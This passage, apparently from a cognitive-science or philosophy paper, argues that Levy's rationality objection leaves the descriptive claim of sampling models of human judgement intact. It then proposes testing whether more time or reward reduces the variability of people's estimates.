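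Levy's argument does not affect the descriptive claim. A model that uses five simulations can predict people's judgements, and even correctly describe the mechanism that produces them, whether or not those judgements are rational. Zednik and Jäkel's programme requires only this descriptive claim.

His point about closeness still suggests a test for the descriptive programme. If people base their judgements on samples, and draw more samples when they have more time or higher rewards, their estimates should then become less variable and move closer to the model's posterior. In a sampling model with independent draws, four times as many samples should halve the standard deviation. If extra time and higher rewards make no difference, either people do not draw more samples or sampling is the wrong account. Researchers would need to measure the number of samples separately to tell which.
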